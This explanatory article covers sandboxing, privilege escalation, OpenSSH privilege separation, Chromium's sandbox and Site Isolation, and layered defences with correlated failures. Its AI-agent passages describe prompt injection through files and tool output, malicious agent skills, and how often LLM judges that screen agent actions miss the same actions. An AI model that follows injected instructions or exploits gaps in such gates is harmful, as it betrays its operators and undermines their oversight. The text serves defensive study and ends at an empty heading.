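# Preventing code execution and containing privilege escalation in sandboxes

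## What is the difference between getting code to run and gaining more privileges?

A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. Web browsers open pages in sandboxes, cloud companies run their customers' programs in them, and developers now use them to run AI agents, programs in which a language model picks actions and carries them out through tools such as a command line. People build sandboxes because an attack usually has two parts. First, hostile code gets to run, often in a minor program with little access to anything valuable. Then it gains permissions, or reaches systems, that nobody gave it. Defenders can try to stop the code from running at all, or they can keep it from gaining further access once it runs.

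ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, lists running malicious code and gaining higher-level permissions as separate goals. It also has separate entries for getting into the network, stealing passwords, moving through the environment, stealing data and doing damage. Few attacks need to achieve all of these goals, and blocking one does not by itself block the others.

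Initial code execution is when untrusted code first runs on a system. The entry point is whatever let it run, which may be a flaw in a program, a deception such as a disguised attachment, or a permission that somebody granted. A privilege is a permission that the system attaches to an account or a program, for instance to read a file or open a network connection. Code that takes over a program normally starts with only that program's privileges. Privilege escalation means gaining permissions that the running code was not given. MITRE observes that attackers can often enter and explore a network with unprivileged access, but need more to reach their objectives. An attacker whose code is running may therefore have achieved little so far.

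### What enforces a privilege

Permissions protect a system only if the programs they restrict cannot change them. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a simple way to ensure this. The processor has a register that holds the lowest memory address the current program may use and the number of locations it may use from there. The hardware checks every memory reference against these two numbers. The register can be changed only when a certain bit in the processor is on, and that bit is on only while one trusted program, the supervisor, is running. An ordinary program can turn the bit on only with an instruction that simultaneously transfers control to the supervisor at a predetermined location. The program can therefore request a service from the supervisor without gaining the supervisor's privileges.

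The supervisor's modern counterpart is the kernel, the core of an operating system. It controls access to hardware, files and other programs. Programs use system calls to get services from it. User accounts are a layer above the kernel, and on a Unix-like system the account with full control is called root.

A container is a set of programs to which the kernel gives a separate view of the files, the running programs and the network. *Securely deploying AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for people who run its coding agent, Claude Code, explains that system calls from inside a container go straight to the kernel that runs the whole machine, because the container has no kernel of its own. A flaw in that kernel could therefore let a program escape the container. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs its own kernel. The system inside it is called the guest, and the real machine underneath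 is the host. A flaw in the guest's kernel does not directly compromise the host, but Anthropic warns that virtual machines are not automatically the stronger choice, since their isolation depends on the hypervisor (the software that runs them) and on the code that imitates hardware devices for the guest.

Whatever mechanism enforces permissions, someone has to decide which ones each program gets. Saltzer and Schroeder's answer was least privilege: every program and every user should have the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their main argument was that this limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also means that when someone misuses a privilege, only the few programs that hold it need an audit, and it helps designers decide where to put barriers within the system. Penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems had all shown that users could write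 programs that obtained information without authorisation. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that no one knew how to build a system without flaws, so they offered least privilege and seven other design principles to make flaws fewer and less serious. They presented these principles as warnings more than as absolute rules.

### A file converter, step by step

Suppose a website converts uploaded documents into PDFs. The converter runs in a container on a cloud server, under an ordinary account. A helper program in the same container runs as root and uses a cloud credential (a secret key that proves an account's identity) to fetch the uploads from storage. By mistake, the same credential also gives access to the company's customer database.

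An attacker uploads a malicious file to a PDF converter. A flaw in the converter, the entry point, lets part of the file run as code. This is the initial code execution. The operator could have prevented it by installing the update that fixes the flaw, or by refusing rarely used document formats. To reduce the impact, the operator could start a fresh converter for each job, under an account that can only read one upload and write one PDF. The attacker would then control a program that can read only the attacker's own document.

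In this story the operator did neither, and the code tries to become root inside the container. Some programs run with their owner's rights no matter who starts them, and a badly chosen one can give an ordinary account root access. The hardened container configuration in Anthropic's guide has a setting that blocks this route, and it also removes special system powers that could help an attacker escalate. Neither measure fixes a kernel flaw. If the code does become root, a different setting limits the consequences by mapping root inside the container to an unprivileged account on the host, so code that later broke out would have few rights there.

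An attacker can escalate privileges sideways as well as upward to root. OWASP's *Testing for Privilege Escalation* (2024), part of a manual from a software security foundation, distinguishes vertical escalation, where the attacker gains the access of a more privileged account, from horizontal escalation, where the attacker gains the access of a similarly configured account. The standard example of horizontal escalation is a bank customer who can see another customer's data. In the converter, code from one customer's document might read a confidential contract that another customer uploaded a minute earlier. Both jobs run at the same low privilege level, so a defender who watches only for code becoming root would miss the leak. MITRE's catalogue covers both directions, since several of its entries under privilege escalation concern code that takes on the identity of another user, who may or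 may not have higher privileges.

The attacker's code, now running as root, opens the helper's settings and copies the cloud credential. This requires no software flaw, because root inside the container is allowed to read that file. Keeping the credential out of the container prevents the theft. Anthropic recommends using a proxy, an intermediary program outside the boundary, which adds the credential to each outgoing request. Code inside the container can still send requests through the proxy, but it cannot read or copy the credential. If the credential must stay inside, least privilege reduces the impact, because a credential that opens only the upload storage cannot open the customer database.

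With the copied key, the code connects to the database and reads the customer records. Moving from one compromised system to others, often with credentials found on the first, is called lateral movement. An egress control, which limits the outside addresses a program may contact and what it may send them, could have blocked the connection, since a file converter doesn't need the customer database. The impact would also have been smaller if the database had offered this account a narrow service instead of the raw table. Saltzer and Schroeder called this arrangement a protected subsystem, in which only certain programs may access the data and everyone else must call those programs at fixed entry points. In one of their examples, a user may learn the average of a set of values but not the individual values.

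The impact of a compromise is the harm that follows it. Saltzer and Schroeder sorted violations into the unauthorised release of information, its unauthorised modification, and the denial of its use to people entitled to it. Reading the customer database is a release. MITRE's impact category is narrower. It covers the manipulation, interruption and destruction of systems and data, and MITRE lists theft separately. The wider sense is more useful for judging a sandbox, because leaked customer records harm a company even if the database still works.

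If the converter had run as root, the chain would have been one step shorter. The malicious file would have given the attacker root as soon as its code ran, with nothing left to escalate inside the container. Getting code to run and gaining more privileges are separate steps only where someone has restricted permissions. The size of the second step depends on how much the attacker needs beyond what the first compromised program may do.

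The attacker also never escaped the container. A sandbox escape means acting outside the sandbox's boundary, on the host or on another system. MITRE's *Escape to Host* (2021), the entry for breakouts from containers and virtual machines, lists many routes that rely on configuration mistakes, such as a container that can write to the host's own files or command the software that manages containers. Others depend on flaws in the host's software. MITRE's *TID-207*, from a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, describes escape as something code may attempt once it is running inside the container, and notes that a single weakness can be enough. The converter's attacker didn't need such a weakness to get into the database, because the container held the key and permitted the network connection.

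### How code comes to run in an AI agent's sandbox

The file converter ran the attacker's code by accident, but an AI agent may be designed to run code. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) describes how such an agent works. Software called the runtime combines the user's request, the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools into a list of messages, which it sends to the language model. The model returns text that may include a call to a tool, such as a web search or a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The runtime executes the call, adds the result to the list and sends the whole list back to the model. This repeats until the task is complete. Untrusted code can enter this loop in three ways.

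The most traditional way to get code to run is to exploit a software flaw in the runtime or one of its tools, like the flaw in the converter. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, had more than 100 entries in the public register of known vulnerabilities by May 2026, of which Pirch and colleagues count 5 as critical and 41 as high-severity. These entries cover flaws of every kind, not only those that let an attacker run code, but their number suggests that agent software is no more secure than other new software.

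Prompt injection works without such a flaw. It is text that an agent reads and follows as instructions, against the interest of its user or operator. In Anthropic's example, a coding agent reads a repository's README (its introductory file), as it normally would, and follows unusual instructions it finds there. This is hard to rule out because the agent's loop can mix trusted and untrusted material. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, both kinds shared one message list, and one tool's output could influence the next call, even to the point of injecting shell commands. Add-ons can deceive in a similar way. Agents of this type can install third-party "skills", some of which include their own programs, and in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones.

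The remaining way to get code running is ordinary use, where a coding agent writes a program and runs it because the user asked it to. Even without an attack, the operator has good reason not to trust the code. No person wrote it, and no one may have read it. Anthropic lists plain model error beside prompt injection as a cause of unintended actions. The code runs because the operator gave the agent permission to run it. The operator can withdraw that permission or require approval for particular commands, but an agent that writes and tests software has to be allowed to run code. That leaves the operator to block what could follow, including privilege escalation, credential theft and movement to other systems.

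Suppose the website replaces its converter with an agent that writes a short conversion script for each upload. Fixing the old flaw no longer prevents the first step, because the service now works by running new code. The later controls still apply, so the key should stay outside the container and the database should refuse the connection, whether the script came from an attacker, a model misled by a hidden instruction, or a model that made a mistake.

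Pirch and colleagues reach a similar position by comparing agents with operating systems. They treat the model as an untrusted user, the tools as system calls and the runtime as the kernel, and they argue that the runtime must enforce its rules even when an attacker completely controls the model. Many current agents don't meet this standard. The model's decisions, tool execution and file access often sit in a single zone of trust, and some security rules exist only in the model's instructions, which later text can override. In such an agent, anyone who steers the model already has all the runtime's privileges, so execution and escalation are no longer distinct, much as with a converter running as root. Pirch and colleagues studied open, extensible assistants of the OpenClaw type and left out coding agents, whose boundaries they consider more tightly controlled, so the finding does not apply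 to every product.

### Each label depends on a boundary

The same event can be both a sandbox escape and initial code execution. Suppose the converter's container runs inside a virtual machine, and the attacker's code breaks out of the container. For the person who runs the container, this is a sandbox escape. For the guest system around it, this is initial code execution, and the weakness in the container was the entry point. The host is not yet affected. If the code then breaks out of the virtual machine too, that is a sandbox escape for the person who runs the virtual machine and initial code execution for the host. MITRE notes that access to a host can give an attacker access to the other containers and virtual machines on it and a base for lateral movement. The first event in the database team's records would be a login with a genuine key.

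The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the industry's scale for the severity of flaws, has moved toward this distinction. According to Dark Reading's *CVSS 4.0 Offers Significantly More Patching Context*, the previous version allowed a generalised assessment of a flaw's effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability, while version 4.0 rates the effect on the vulnerable system separately from the effect on subsequent systems. A single assessment was not enough for flaws like the one in the file converter. Within the container, that flaw exposes a handful of documents, but its effect on subsequent systems depends on a credential and a network rule unrelated to converting files.

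## Why do browser and server designers assume that some attacks will get in?

OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers over a network, once had the same weakness as a file converter that runs as root. Its server started a new process (a running program with its own memory) for each incoming connection, and that process kept root privileges until the connection closed. It needed them to use the server's secret key and to open terminals for users. But it also read data from users who had not yet proved who they were, so one exploitable mistake in the code that handled this data could give the sender root.

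Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) argued in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* that more careful programming would not be enough to keep attackers out. Some errors are inevitable in a complex application, and even a carefully written one relies on libraries that other people may have written with less care. A sandbox around the whole server would not help much either. Because it cannot detect whether a user has logged in, it has to permit everything that a logged-in user may do, and an attacker who takes over the server can then do the same. Provos and his colleagues therefore split the program itself, a method they called privilege separation.

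### How OpenSSH separates its privileges

The process that handles a new connection becomes a monitor. It keeps its root privileges and starts a child process that gives up all its privileges. The child runs under an otherwise unused account and can see only an empty directory, in which it may not create files. All data from the network goes to the child. When a step requires a privilege, the child sends a request to the monitor, which checks the request, does the work and returns the result.

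The monitor accepts only a few requests, and the list changes as the login proceeds. At the start, the child can make two requests, each only once. One is for the numbers that the two sides will use to compute an encryption key, and the monitor looks these up in a file. The other is for a signature on the key exchange, which proves to the user that this is the right server. The monitor returns the signature without revealing the secret key. Next, the child can only request a check of whether a user name may log in, and after that the monitor will check a password or a public key. If the child sends a request that is not permitted at that point, the monitor shuts down.

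The monitor also decides whether a login has succeeded, so an attacker who controls the child can't declare it successful. After a successful login, the first child hands over its data and exits, and the monitor starts a new child with only that user's privileges. If the user needs a terminal, the monitor opens it and gives the child access to only that open file.

Provos and colleagues counted 17,589 lines of code that now ran without special privileges and 8,391 that still ran with them, or about 68 and 32 per cent. These figures include the encryption and compression libraries. The monitor accounts for only 900 lines. If programming errors are spread evenly, two thirds of them would no longer lead to privilege escalation. The researchers called this a back-of-the-envelope analysis. It is rough because an attacker can use an error only if hostile data reaches it, and the privileged third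 still contains the code that checks passwords and signatures from strangers.

Flaws found in OpenSSH are better evidence. Provos and colleagues discussed five, some of which were still unknown when they designed privilege separation. Three allowed a stranger to become root without logging in. They were in a function that processes network packets, the zlib compression library and the code for challenge-response login. The other two allowed a logged-in user to become root. With privilege separation, the stranger would have controlled only an unprivileged process confined to an empty directory, and the logged-in user would have gained no additional privileges. The zlib flaw supports the paper's case against relying on careful programming, since no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found it.

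An attacker who controls the child can still open connections to the local network, slow the machine down, or send malformed requests to look for an error in the monitor. The analysis also assumes that the kernel's system calls are secure. Separating the child from the monitor added little delay, as a login took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. OpenSSH has since made this separation mandatory.

### How Chromium separates the user from the web

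Web browsers have a larger version of this problem because they constantly read files and run programs from strangers. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes how Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, deals with it. Most browsers at the time ran as a single unit, often with all of the user's permissions, so an attacker who exploited a flaw in the image decoder, for example, could read the user's files or install software.

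Chromium has two main parts. The rendering engine, or renderer, reads a page's code, runs its scripts and produces a picture of the page. The browser kernel, which is separate from the operating system's kernel, holds the saved passwords and cookies (small files that keep a user logged in to a website) and handles the network, the screen and the disk. Chromium runs each renderer in a sandbox that blocks nearly all direct access to the operating system, so the renderer has to go through the browser kernel.

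The designers put the error-prone work in the renderer even when this was awkward. To show a website's icon next to its address, the browser kernel downloads the image and passes it to a renderer, which decodes it and returns a plain grid of pixels for the browser kernel to copy to the screen. A malicious icon can therefore take over a renderer at most.

Barth and colleagues' threat model for Chromium assumes that the attacker owns a website with a valid security certificate, which together cost about five dollars, and can get the user to visit it. It also assumes that the attacker knows an unpatched flaw that lets code run in the browser, so the design takes initial code execution as given. Chromium tries to prevent the attacker from installing lasting malware, recording keystrokes typed into other programs, and stealing files from the disk. The model excludes phishing, theft of data from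 other websites, and attacks on servers behind a company's firewall.

Much of the protection depends on what the browser kernel will do for a renderer. Web pages have to be able to upload files, but a compromised renderer could steal any file if it could choose which ones to upload. So the browser kernel displays the file picker itself, and the user's selection permits that renderer to upload that file. The browser kernel will also fetch any web address for a renderer, but it refuses most renderers' requests for files on the user's disk.

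This refusal was useful even before the first public release. The team discovered that a page could exploit the renderer's handling of XML, a data format, to load content from other addresses. When they tried it, the browser kernel blocked the request for a local file but delivered content from other websites, because the design was never meant to prevent that.

Barth and colleagues estimated how much the split would help in general by looking at the flaws that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched between July 2007 and July 2008. Of 129 flaws, 87 were in code that Chromium would have placed in the renderer. Of the 129, 54 let an attacker run code of their choice, and the sandbox would have mitigated 38 of those, or about 70 per cent. Another 11 would have been in the browser kernel, and the team could not classify the remaining 5.

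Moving more code into the sandbox would not have helped with 8 of those 11. In these cases, the browser had failed to check what it passed to the operating system, and some part of a browser has to call the operating system. The authors considered counts of flaws an imperfect measure, partly because each company reports them differently. The estimate also leaves out plug-ins such as Flash, which by default ran outside the sandbox with all the user's permissions.

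### Why one sandbox for the whole web was not enough

The 2008 design protected the user's computer from the web, but it did little to protect one website from another. The renderer enforced the same-origin policy, the rule that keeps a page from reading another site's data, so attackers who took over a renderer could ignore it. They could collect the user's cookies for every website and read every password stored in the browser without escaping the sandbox. As people moved their mail and banking online, this data became a large part of what an attacker might want.

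*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes two ways to reach another site's data. The first is to exploit a flaw in the renderer. A malicious page can embed a victim's page in a frame, and older versions of Chrome would load both into the same process, where only the renderer's own checks kept them apart. The second, which needs no flaw in the browser, is to use attacks like Spectre and Meltdown, which exploit the way processors run instructions before knowing whether they are needed. Researchers had shown that scripts on a web page could use such attacks to read memory elsewhere in the same process.

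Site Isolation gives each site its own renderer processes. If a news page contains a frame from an advertising company, Chrome draws the two in separate processes and combines the images elsewhere. The privileged browser process records which site each renderer belongs to. When a renderer requests cookies, saved passwords or stored data, the browser process checks this record instead of relying on the renderer to identify its own site. An uncompromised renderer would never request another site's cookies, so the browser process can treat such a request as a sign of compromise and shut the renderer down.

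Separate processes would be of little use if a page could still load another site's private data into its own memory. A page can, for example, request someone's bank statement as an image. The image would fail to display, but the data would already be in the page's memory. Chrome therefore filters responses before they reach the renderer, and blocks other sites' HTML, XML and JSON (formats that often carry private data) when the content matches its declared type. It can't block everything, because pages legitimately load images, video and scripts from other sites.

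Adding Site Isolation to Chrome took five years, touched about 450,000 lines of code and increased the browser's memory use by 9 to 13 per cent. Reis and colleagues found 94 flaws reported between 2014 and 2018 that let an attacker get past the same-origin policy and read other sites' pages. Site Isolation mitigates flaws of that kind. New reports of such bypasses fell from nine in the six months before the launch to two in the six months after. These numbers are small, and the fall may partly reflect researchers turning to other targets. The team expected attention to shift to flaws in Site Isolation and to the images and media it leaves unprotected.

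According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Site Isolation has been on by default for all sites on desktop computers since Chrome 67, and on Android for sites that users log in to since Chrome 77. Debian, a Linux distribution that includes Chromium, lists one of its flaws, which let a crafted web page bypass Site Isolation in versions of Chrome before 157. Chromium's developers rated the flaw's severity as low.

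### Treating the renderer as already compromised

Chromium's security documentation now applies the same assumption to the whole browser. Even if an attacker can run any code inside a renderer's sandbox and forge messages to the privileged parts, the attacker must not be able to read another site's cookies, passwords or storage, access the microphone without the user's consent, or fake the parts of the window that users rely on for security. A newly discovered hole in these protections counts as a security bug even though only an attacker who has already taken over a renderer can use it, and Google may pay a reward for it.

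The documentation also lists gaps. Some sites on Android still share a renderer because phones have fewer resources. On every platform, a compromised renderer may be able to send another site a request with certain cookies that such requests should not include.

*The Chromium Chronicle #5* (Ade, 2019) told Chromium developers who write privileged code to validate every message: "Assume all other processes are already compromised and out to trick you."

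A related rule determines where new code may run. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells developers to combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Chrome's security team generally refuses new features that combine all three. Input is untrustworthy if it comes from an unverified source or has a complicated format. In unsafe languages such as C and C++, a mistake can corrupt the program's memory, which attackers can often exploit to run code. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java prevent most such mistakes. In March 2019, all but about 5 of Chromium's 130 public critical-severity bugs were obviously due to memory corruption.

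The file converter that runs as root would break this rule if it were written in C++. Its developers could comply by rewriting it in Rust or taking away its privileges. They could also accept only documents that verifiably come from a trusted company, but that would defeat the purpose of a public converter.

Developers can also do the dangerous work at low privilege and pass on a simpler result. PNG, a common image format, is complicated, and its decoder has had memory errors. A sandboxed process can turn the PNG into a plain list of pixels and send that to the privileged process. Even if an attacker used a malicious PNG to take over the sandboxed process, they could only send data that much simpler code will read. That code may have errors too, but there is less of it to check, and Chromium's developers can test it heavily with random input. Some older code still breaks the rule. On Windows,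 the process that handles network traffic is written in C++, reads untrusted data, and has no sandbox by default.

### Does the interface hold?

These designs make sense only if flaws keep turning up in complex parsers and people can check the interface behind the parsers more thoroughly than the parsers themselves. Recent numbers support the first assumption. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Chrome 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists another 370 security fixes in a July update to Chrome 151, and Google (2026) lists 327 in an August update to Chrome 152. Google attributes the jump to AI models that search the code and propose fixes, so it probably reflects the search more than the quality of recent code. The totals also cover the whole browser, not just its parsers.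 Still, they show how many flaws had remained in a program that specialists had examined for years.

The evidence on the interface is more mixed. OpenSSH fits the argument well, since its monitor has 900 lines of code and accepts only a few kinds of request. Chromium fits less well because its browser kernel already had about 700,000 lines in 2008, compared with roughly a million in the renderer, and Site Isolation gave the privileged side more decisions to make. A simple message format makes it easier to read a request safely, but the browser still has to decide correctly whether to grant it.

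In early 2026, Google's AI tools found a flaw of this sort that had been in the code for over 13 years. A compromised renderer could have used it to make the browser read local files. File theft was one of the three things the 2008 design was meant to prevent.

Both the interface and the operating system's kernel beneath it have flaws. Defenders of the design can reply that an attacker now needs a flaw in the renderer as well as one in the interface or the kernel. A longer exploit chain takes more work to build and has more steps that can fail, but each added barrier provides less safety if the same weakness can defeat several of them.

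*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 90 zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available, that Google's threat analysts tracked in 2025. Fewer than 10 per cent were in browsers, a historic low. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that browser hardening works, but they also believe that attackers have become better at hiding, so part of the decline may be due to attacks that investigators missed.

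Investigators found more complete exploit chains in 2025 than in earlier years, when they had sometimes recovered only part of a chain. Several of the 2025 chains included three or more flaws. In one case, attackers used a flaw in Chrome's renderer, another in the software for a phone's graphics chip and a third in the driver that connects this software to the kernel. This is roughly what the designers would hope for, since each boundary took a separate flaw. But in another case, a single flaw in Android took attackers from a compromised renderer to a service with system-level privileges.

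Each browser sandbox escape that Charrier and colleagues analysed targeted components of a particular operating system or device, and none exploited a general flaw in the browser's sandbox. This reflects fairly well on the sandbox, but one escape still passed through Chrome's own message system, which had failed to validate what a renderer sent.

Attackers can also avoid the long chain. Charrier and colleagues describe some who needed fewer flaws, or just one, because they sought access to only a single application or service. Attackers don't need to escape from a compromised process if it already holds the data they want. This was the reason for Site Isolation. Others chose targets with fewer barriers. Almost half of the year's zero-days were in business software and equipment, including the security and networking devices at the edge of company networks, where one flaw may be enough for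 a breach.

The work of building a long chain matters less to some attackers, because they can buy one. In 2025, Google's analysts for the first time attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell such capabilities to customers, than to traditional state espionage groups. AI may reduce the work further. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case in which the company identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI.

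The same tools help defenders find flaws first, and fixing one link breaks a chain until the attacker finds a replacement. But a fix protects users only after they install it. Chromium's source code is public, so attackers can study a fix as soon as it appears there, while most users typically don't receive it for weeks. Google now merges security fixes directly into the current release according to their severity, and is testing two security updates a week. Chrome also has to restart before an update takes effect, and many people put that off.

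## When does limiting damage reduce risk more than preventing entry?

Fixing flaws in a browser's renderer and strengthening its sandbox both protect the user, but a team with limited time has to decide how much of each to do. It can compare them by estimating the loss that would remain after each. For one run of a program, the expected loss is

E = h × (p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₖcₖ)

Here E is the average loss per run, and h is the chance that a run executes hostile code. That code may end up in any of k places, such as inside the sandbox, on the host or in a customer database. For place i, pᵢ is the chance that hostile code ends up there, and cᵢ is the total loss if it does. The chances p₁ to pₖ add up to 1 because each hostile run ends in exactly one place. The expected yearly loss is E times the number of runs in a year.

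Prevention lowers h, and a sandbox lowers the chance that hostile code ends up where it can cause a large loss. Moving credentials or customer files out of reach lowers the loss wherever the code does end up.

### An invented example

Suppose a company runs 10,000 programs a year in a sandbox and 0.1 per cent of them, or ten, are hostile. Each hostile program has a 2 per cent chance of escaping. It costs the company 1,000 dollars if it stays inside and 1,000,000 dollars if it escapes. The average cost of a hostile run is 0.98 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,980 dollars, so the ten cost an average of 209,800 dollars a year.

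| Situation | Hostile runs a year | Chance of escape | Expected yearly loss (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2% | 209,800 |
| Half as many hostile runs | 5 | 2% | 104,900 |
| Half the chance of escape | 10 | 1% | 109,900 |
| Every run hostile | 10,000 | 2% | 209,800,000 |
| Every run hostile, half the chance of escape | 10,000 | 1% | 109,900,000 |

Halving the hostile runs reduces the yearly loss slightly more than halving the escapes, because it also prevents some of the loss inside the sandbox. Prevention is therefore the better choice when both can improve by the same proportion at the same price. But the proportions and prices usually differ, so containment can reduce the loss more for the same money. If the money that would halve the hostile runs could instead cut the chance of escape to 0.2 per cent, the yearly loss would fall to 29,980 dollars.

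Containment also can't prevent losses inside the sandbox, which would cost this company 10,000 dollars a year even if nothing escaped. If someone had left customer records in the sandbox, so that each hostile run cost 100,000 dollars even without escaping, the yearly loss would be 1,180,000 dollars. Halving the escapes would reduce it only to 1,090,000, while halving the hostile runs would reduce it to 590,000. Chrome had similarly valuable data inside its sandbox when a single renderer could read the user's cookies for every website.

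The last two rows of the table describe a service that runs strangers' code. Its operator can't tell which customers are attackers and has to plan as if every run were hostile, so h is 1 and prevention can't reduce it. The operator can still give each stranger a separate sandbox that contains only that stranger's own files, which brings the loss inside the sandbox close to zero. The chance of escape would then have to be about 1 in 48,000 to bring the yearly loss back to 209,800 dollars.

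An AI agent that runs code by design is somewhere between these cases, and its operator may not know where. In the example, halving escapes saves $99,900 a year if 0.1 per cent of runs are hostile and $9,990,000 if 10 per cent are. An operator who suspects that the hostile share is high, or can't reduce it, therefore has good reason to spend on containment first.

### When failure rates multiply

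One barrier is unlikely to hold 47,999 times out of 48,000, so designers add more. If two barriers each fail 1 per cent of the time and fail independently, both fail 0.01 per cent of the time. They are independent if learning that one has failed doesn't change the chance that the other has.

Now suppose that half of each layer's failures come from one shared cause. That cause defeats both layers 0.5 per cent of the time, and their separate failures coincide another 0.0025 per cent of the time. Together the layers fail about 0.5 per cent of the time, fifty times the rate obtained by multiplying their individual failure rates, so adding the second layer halves the failure rate instead of dividing it by a hundred.

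A flaw in the kernel beneath two nested containers can defeat both. Several sandboxes may also depend on one service, like the one that supplied software packages in OpenAI's test environment in July 2026. Multiplying the failure rates of such protections as if they were independent is a mistake, though a tempting one because the result is so small. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which examines whether different AI safety techniques would fail together, gives an example in which ten protections that each fail one time in ten all fail together only once in ten billion, provided they are independent.

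### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting each other, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

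Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their output with that of a program that had already been through several million tests.

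Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, while independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Using programs from two universities did not help much, since the shared faults found in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both.

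Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounded numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working independently still make mistakes in the same places.

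Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment had followed a casual process with too little testing, and that a disciplined one would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA experiment in which identical faults had been rare. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, from around 1990, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults without testing whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults differ. They also saw no basis for calling the programs in their own experiment poor, because those programs had failed on only 0.07 per cent of inputs on average.

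The reply is one side's account, but it cites a separate experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. For that study, a NASA-led group had 20 more programs written at four universities, using a method close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, the group, which included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

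Voting among the extra versions still made the system much more reliable. In the original experiment, groups of three programs failed on 0.004 per cent of inputs, about one eighteenth of the average for a single program. Based on the published rates, independent failures would have given a figure nearer 0.0001 per cent, so the independence assumption understated the failure rate by a factor of about forty.

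Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they used. The programs were also short, at most 1,004 lines, and the inputs were random, not chosen to make several programs fail.

### Diversity against attackers

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied this research to attacks. They considered two intrusion detectors watching the same network, where an attack succeeds if both miss it. The chance that both miss the next attack is

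J = Q₁ × Q₂ + cov

Q₁ and Q₂ are the detectors' average miss rates, weighted by how likely each attack is. The last term is a covariance, which is positive if the detectors tend to miss the same attacks and negative if each tends to catch the attacks the other misses.

An example shows how large this term can be. Suppose one attack in ten is hard to detect, and each of two detectors misses half of the hard attacks and none of the easy ones. Each detector misses 5 per cent of attacks on average, so multiplying the two rates suggests that 0.25 per cent get past both. But even though the detectors fail independently on any given attack, both miss a quarter of the hard attacks, which is 2.5 per cent of all attacks. With the same average miss rates, no attack would get past both if each detector caught every attack that the other might miss.

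Designers can therefore hope for better than independence between layers. Littlewood and Strigini describe "separation", which isolates the layers from common causes of failure, and "forced diversity", which makes them work in different ways. With "tailored diversity", the designer chooses each layer to be strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. That requires knowing how well each detector handles each type of attack, but published tests of the time often gave only an average.

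The right kind of diversity depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini used the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which computers rely on to look up internet addresses. An attacker who must guess a separate password for each server has about 13 times the work. If all the servers have the same back door, an attacker who breaks into one can break into the other twelve with almost no extra work, even if they are far apart. If corrupting one server can corrupt the whole system's answers, each added server gives an attacker another way to corrupt them.

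The same pattern appears in controls on AI agents. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested gates that examine an agent's proposed action before it runs. One gate matched the action's text against 174 fixed rules, and the others asked a language model to judge it. Two of the language-model judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1 per cent of cases, but this happened in 5.2 per cent. The rule gate missed 13.4 per cent, but it and one of these judges both missed only 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their misses were independent.

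A gate's own score also poorly predicted what it would add. Yang gave the rule gate extra rules for cloud services, which cut its miss rate by up to a quarter, depending on how Yang counted actions that a gate referred to a human. But the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through. Yang could not determine how much of the judges' overlap came from similarities between the models and how much came from actions that are hard for any judge.

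Language models have also made extra versions of a program easier to produce, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with N-version programming again. Versions from one model may be less diverse than those written by 27 students. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes this argument about using AI to write, defend and test the same software, because the defender and tester may tend to miss the same flaws that the writer tends to introduce.

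Testing can reveal dependence when failures are as common as they were in Yang's data. It is much less useful for very reliable systems, where joint failures are too rare to observe. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need. So a claim that two sandbox layers fail together once in a million runs will usually rest on an argument about their design.

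### Losses that an average hides

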